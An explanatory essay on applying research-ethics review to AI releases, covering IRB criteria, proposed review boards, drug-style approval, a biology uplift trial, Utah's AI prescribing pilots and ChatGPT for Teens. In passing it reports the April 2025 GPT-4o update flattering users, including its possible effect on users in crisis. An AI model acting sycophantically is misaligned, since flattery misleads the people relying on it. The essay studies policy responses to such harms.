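Even an independent reviewer wouldn't normally make a company publish its findings. OpenAI did publish the link between heavy use and signs of dependence, a finding unfavorable to its product. If it hadn't, the people whose conversations it analyzed would have had no way to know the study existed. The contracts in Anthropic's pilot protect the outside groups' right to publish, but don't cover what Anthropic's own staff learn about its users.

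## What would ethics review of AI releases achieve, and what would it miss?

Most studies of chatbot conversations go ahead without review by an outside ethics board, and so do the releases that produce those conversations. If the law required companies to send each new frontier model to an IRB before release, the board would apply section 46.111 of the Common Rule, which sets the criteria for approving research.

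### What the board would weigh

East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* requires investigators to minimize risks to subjects by using sound research design and avoiding unnecessary risk. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits subjects can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also requires fair selection of subjects, informed consent unless the board waives it, protection of privacy and, where appropriate, a plan to monitor the data for signs of harm. Children and other vulnerable subjects need extra safeguards.

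These criteria could have improved OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A board might have thought it unnecessary to expose hundreds of millions of people to a model that nobody had tested for sycophancy. It could also have asked what results would end the A/B test early, and how flattery might affect a user in crisis. But the board would have asked about flattery only if a member had thought of it, and OpenAI's own testers hadn't flagged it.

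Section 46.111 also limits the risks a board should consider to those that result from the research, leaving out the risks of treatment the subjects would receive anyway. In a hospital, this keeps a board from blaming a study for the dangers of ordinary surgery. An AI company could use the same rule to keep the model itself out of the review. If the company would release the model with or without a study, the research adds only a survey or an analysis of chat logs, and the board would review only that. OHRP reasoned similarly in 2008 when it separated the hospitals' checklist program from Hopkins's analysis of the results. Lawmakers who wanted boards to review releases would have to write that into the law.

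A board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. This protects researchers from a board that might block a study of prison sentences because its members dislike the laws that could follow. But it also covers a safety study of how far a model can help an amateur grow a virus. The board may count the importance of the finding in the study's favor, but may not consider the danger that somebody will use it to plan an attack.

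Many harms from AI come from the product itself rather than from anyone applying a study's findings, as when a criminal uses a released model to break into a hospital's computers. An IRB would still have trouble counting the harm to patients, because section 46.111 requires it to weigh risks to subjects, and the hospital's patients aren't subjects.

### A tiny risk to each of eight billion people

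A chatbot user can consent to the risk of bad advice, but not on behalf of strangers, and asking every stranger would be impractical. Counting the strangers as subjects and waiving their consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the Common Rule measures minimal risk against one person's daily life. Suppose a new model adds one chance in 10,000 of a disaster that would kill a million people. On average, that is 100 deaths. Spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's risk is about one in 80 million, far below the everyday risks that the rule treats as minimal. A board that looked only at each person's risk could therefore approve a release that it would reject if it added the risks up. The board would also have to consider that the deaths would happen all at once and couldn't be reversed.

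### Four other ways to review a release

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2013) proposed a lighter kind of board. A federal agency or the industry itself would commission a statement of principles for consumer research, modeled on the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees with training in fields such as law and engineering. The committee could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit customers, but it would look more closely at a study of, for example, how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

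Calo thought full IRB rules would be a poor fit for companies, which have to move fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He thought a lighter board might still help them avoid scandals, and that the Federal Trade Commission might give some legal protection to companies whose boards were robust and open enough. He admitted that companies would find ways to game the system. A bigger weakness for AI is that the fast track depends on the company's intentions. OpenAI meant its GPT-4o update to please users, so it might well have qualified for the fast track.

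Some AI companies already review their own work. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that Google DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. The paper proposes that AI companies also set up "catastrophic risk review boards", with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Before a company published a paper or shared a model, its board would consider how doing so might contribute to accidents, misuse or a race between developers. The board could recommend going ahead, holding back, or leaving out the dangerous details.

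This covers much of what section 46.111 leaves out. Wasil and colleagues also want researchers to approach the board early, particularly before a large training run, when changing course is still easy. But they let each company decide whether the board's advice is binding, and the board's members would be employees. They acknowledge that reviewers may expect retaliation for advising against a release when they know the company's leaders are eager for it. The plan was for each company to start with its own board, though an outside organization might run such boards later.

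Approval modeled on drug regulation would take the decision away from the company. Under what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation, a developer has to carry out a minimum amount of testing, and the government's permission to sell depends at least partly on the results. They see four places where this fits frontier AI poorly:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but a developer can change a model's behavior overnight by rewriting its instructions.
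- **Nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms.** Drug trials estimate how often a known kind of injury happens, while some feared harms from AI have never happened.
- **The risks can spread.** A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, whereas a model can help one person harm many others.
- **Many organizations are involved.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell the finished service, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval.

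Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable and urges policymakers to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals show that regulators can assess software, but they are weaker evidence that regulators can assess general-purpose models. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model by April 2026.

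| Design | Who reviews | When | What evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB under section 46.111 | A committee at the institution or an independent board | Before a study starts | The study plan and the risks to subjects | The board can stop the study, but not a release that would happen anyway |
| Calo's consumer boards | A small group of employees | Before a new project involving consumers | The project's purpose, judged by agreed principles | Calo doesn't settle this; presumably the company |
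| A company's own review committee | Employees | Regular meetings | Whatever the company asks for | The company's leaders |
| Catastrophic risk review board | Safety, governance and security staff, with outside help if needed | Early in a project and again before release | A questionnaire on catastrophic risks | The board or the leaders, as each company decides |
| Approval modeled on drug regulation | A government agency | Before sale | Tests that meet a required minimum | The agency |

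### Testing a model together with a person

Reviewers would need evidence to approve a release, but most safety tests examine a model without people using it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much more harm people could do with a model than with ordinary tools. Researchers would compare people using web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They would use safe stand-in tasks, since asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it, the "uplift" is 3.

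Vaccaro and colleagues want such trials to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry safety experts, such as a fivefold increase, because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm. They also want national AI safety institutes to register each plan confidentially and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. The reviewers would check whether the study can answer its question, which matters as much here as whether it treats its volunteers well.

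The largest public trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows what such research can do. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

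Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk laboratory virus, a difference well within chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this result just missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

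The trial makes a fivefold increase unlikely for those models and users. It can't rule out a smaller one, because far fewer of the internet group finished than the 19% the researchers had expected. They calculated afterward that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants were also given equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

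The volunteers had strong protection. An independent board, the Advarra IRB, approved the trial, and every participant gave written consent and had safety training. An IRB isn't supposed to weigh how others might use the findings, but Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. The advisory board wasn't fully independent, since two of the trial's funders, including the industry group Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on it.

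The Belmont Report advised studying radically new procedures early. This trial studied models after the public already had them, and it stayed behind the releases throughout. Participants got GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared the following February. An IRB had to approve letting 77 supervised volunteers use the models, but no board had to approve releasing either one to the public.

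Vaccaro and colleagues recognize that large trials take months while models change from week to week. They suggest using older trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. This would save time, but in the biology trial, models that had done very well on biology benchmarks didn't help novices complete the work significantly more often. Researchers would need several trials, with both models that help and models that don't, before they could trust these forecasts.

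### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than most places in supervising a new use of AI before it spreads. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend or adjust particular rules for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026 the office let the company Nolla Health use AI to diagnose mild acne and write new prescriptions for it.

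In Utah's pilot of AI that issues initial prescriptions, physician oversight loosens as experience grows. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a somewhat different account, in which two independent physicians approve each early prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage once the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a reason to stop, such as pregnancy. The last stage requires monthly audits of at least a tenth of the volume.

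The AI can prescribe only a few creams and other skin treatments. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and a physician must then resume approving every prescription. Patients can ask to talk to a human doctor at any time for free.

This is close to what the National Commission wanted from its "medical practice committees", except that the Utah office can end a pilot. The office says it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence on whether the state should change its rules, which sounds much like research. It doesn't mention an IRB in its account of the approval process. Instead, several clinicians and regulators examine each proposal, and they judge both the AI and the plan for studying it.

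A 95% agreement rate means that the AI mostly does what doctors would do, but it doesn't measure whether patients' skin improves. The early stages could also miss rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious error in one prescription per 1,000, and each patient received one prescription, there would be about a 61% chance of no such error among the first 500 patients. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for a drug that affects the heart.

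The state ran into this problem with an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew doctors' prescriptions. Under the original agreement, Doctronic could loosen physician review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later required 250 within each group of medications, so experience with one kind of drug no longer counts toward another. It also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

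On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called each agreement like Doctronic's "a controlled test" and reminded the members that their role was advisory. Utah has since given a working group of the board a regular part in reviewing proposals, but the state still makes the decision.

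That month, Bressman called the Doctronic pilot an experiment and objected that companies were setting their own benchmarks and promising to study performance later. The state answers that companies may propose benchmarks but regulators must approve them. Bressman would instead license clinical AI roughly as states license doctors, with common standards of competence and continued monitoring under a central authority. Bressman also argues that risks such as sycophancy and invented facts should be "measured before deployment".

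The first stage of a Utah pilot partly does this, because a physician can catch a mistake before the patient gets the drug. National standards would protect patients better than separate deals with individual companies, but those standards need evidence, and a closely supervised pilot with mild drugs is a reasonable way to produce it. Bressman's criticism will be harder to answer if Utah loosens review for riskier drugs after equally few patients.

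### ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a version of its chatbot for younger users in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. The company automatically places people in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The new version can guide students through homework instead of just giving them the answers, remind them to take breaks, and notify parents in some high-risk situations. It has stricter safeguards on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and it is not supposed to use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence.

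Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for independent studies of how generative AI affects people of the same ages. Applicants who wanted to study minors had to explain which ethics board would review the work, how they would obtain consent and the teenagers' own agreement, and what they would do if a participant revealed being in danger. OpenAI planned to choose the projects by November 13 and asked for a progress report in early 2027. It encouraged researchers to publish but didn't require it.

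The blog post *The Experiment Already Running* by SmarterArticles (2026) criticizes OpenAI for releasing the product first and then paying people to find out what such products do. A psychologist who wants to interview 30 teenagers with OpenAI's money has to explain how an ethics board will review the interviews, but OpenAI moved all its teenage users to a new version without having to consult one.

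But teenagers were already using ChatGPT, and most of the changes add protection, so keeping them on the old version until studies were finished could have been worse for them. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI gave up a good chance to learn whether some of the changes helped. It could have given every teenager the self-harm safeguards at once, introduced the break reminders and homework guidance to groups of teenagers in random order over a few months, and compared the early groups with the late ones. Researchers who start in 2027 will have no similar group still using the old version.

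Belmont's advice applies strongly here, even though a chatbot isn't a medical procedure. Very large numbers of teenagers use these products, and the feared harms, such as loneliness and dependence, develop slowly and are common at that age anyway. Ordinary use is therefore unlikely to reveal them, just as ordinary care did not reveal which oxygen target was safer for premature infants.

### Would review make companies study less?

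If OpenAI had introduced those features in random order, the rollout would have looked much more like research on minors than an ordinary launch does. A law that required review only for releases with a study attached would therefore give companies a reason to leave the study out. This is the main objection to extending research ethics to AI releases. Gawande made the same complaint about hospitals, and the EU's testing rules have a similar problem with timing. Such a law would also give the A/B illusion legal force.

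Companies would still measure which version people like, because they need to know. They would be more likely to drop questions about loneliness or dependence, because the answers are less useful for sales and could embarrass them. The public would then lose the studies it has most reason to want. Companies could also collect the same data without writing down a general question, since reviewers infer a project's purpose largely from its documents.

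The best reply is that how much review an activity gets should depend on its risk, whatever the company calls it. Then a launch to all teenagers at once would need at least as much scrutiny as a gradual launch with a comparison group, and a good plan for learning from the launch would count in the company's favor. Drug regulation goes furthest in this direction, because a company generally can't sell a drug without running trials. Calo's proposal to legally protect companies with strong review boards is milder, because it would reward study without requiring it.

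Someone has to judge the risk before the evidence is in, which is largely why a test based on purpose is convenient. Still, regulators can know some relevant things beforehand. They can ask how many people will use the model, whether it could seriously harm people who don't, and whether the company could withdraw it.

Ethics review would also require deciding which changes count as a new release. If OpenAI had needed approval to change GPT-4o's instructions, it would have taken longer to reduce the model's flattery. The Common Rule avoids this kind of delay by letting investigators change an approved study without waiting for approval when subjects face an immediate hazard. A similar exception would work for AI if companies had to report the change promptly.

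### How much would review slow things down?

Critics of IRBs have long complained about delay and inconsistent decisions. The interruption of the Michigan checklist project supports their complaint, although clearer rules about what needs review might have prevented it. In the eight-week biology trial, review evidently didn't prevent the researchers from adjusting the study while it was running. They changed a requirement on the second day because so few people were meeting it, and Advarra approved this and the other amendments.

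Review of releases might not take long either. Wasil and colleagues suggested a deadline of about two weeks and thought that, at the publication rates of the time, a company's board would need to examine only three to ten major decisions in full. A trial with human volunteers takes months to run and analyze. If approval depended on one, the trial would cause most of the delay, and the delay would be a much more serious problem because a useful model might be months old before anyone could use it.

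The benefits of review are harder to measure than the delays. Nobody can observe the injuries a board prevented by rejecting a bad plan, and a board that only corrects consent forms may prevent very few. This is a reason to reserve outside review for releases where a mistake could cause severe harm, and to check whether the reviewers change anything.

### Relying on lawsuits and consumer law instead

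Product liability and consumer protection law avoid these delays, because a company can release a harmless update without asking for approval. Regulators can also demand information, as the Federal Trade Commission did in September 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to supply statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and describe the safeguards they had tested, SmarterArticles reports. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot isn't human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The order and the California law apply whether or not anyone is running a study. But a company can't hand over the results of tests it never ran, and the fear of lawsuits may be another reason not to run them.

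Courts are also slow. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death that August, alleging that the product was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denies the allegations. SmarterArticles reported in October 2026 that the case still had no trial date. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched a new product for people of Raine's age.

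Utah combines review with liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Companies in these pilots must also have malpractice coverage for the AI's mistakes or set aside their own money to cover them. Patients can therefore sue over a bad prescription even though the state allowed the test. This works for acne treatment because a patient can usually tell where the prescription came from, and the company or its insurer can afford to pay. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, victims probably couldn't trace the harm to the model, and the company and its insurer probably couldn't afford to compensate them.
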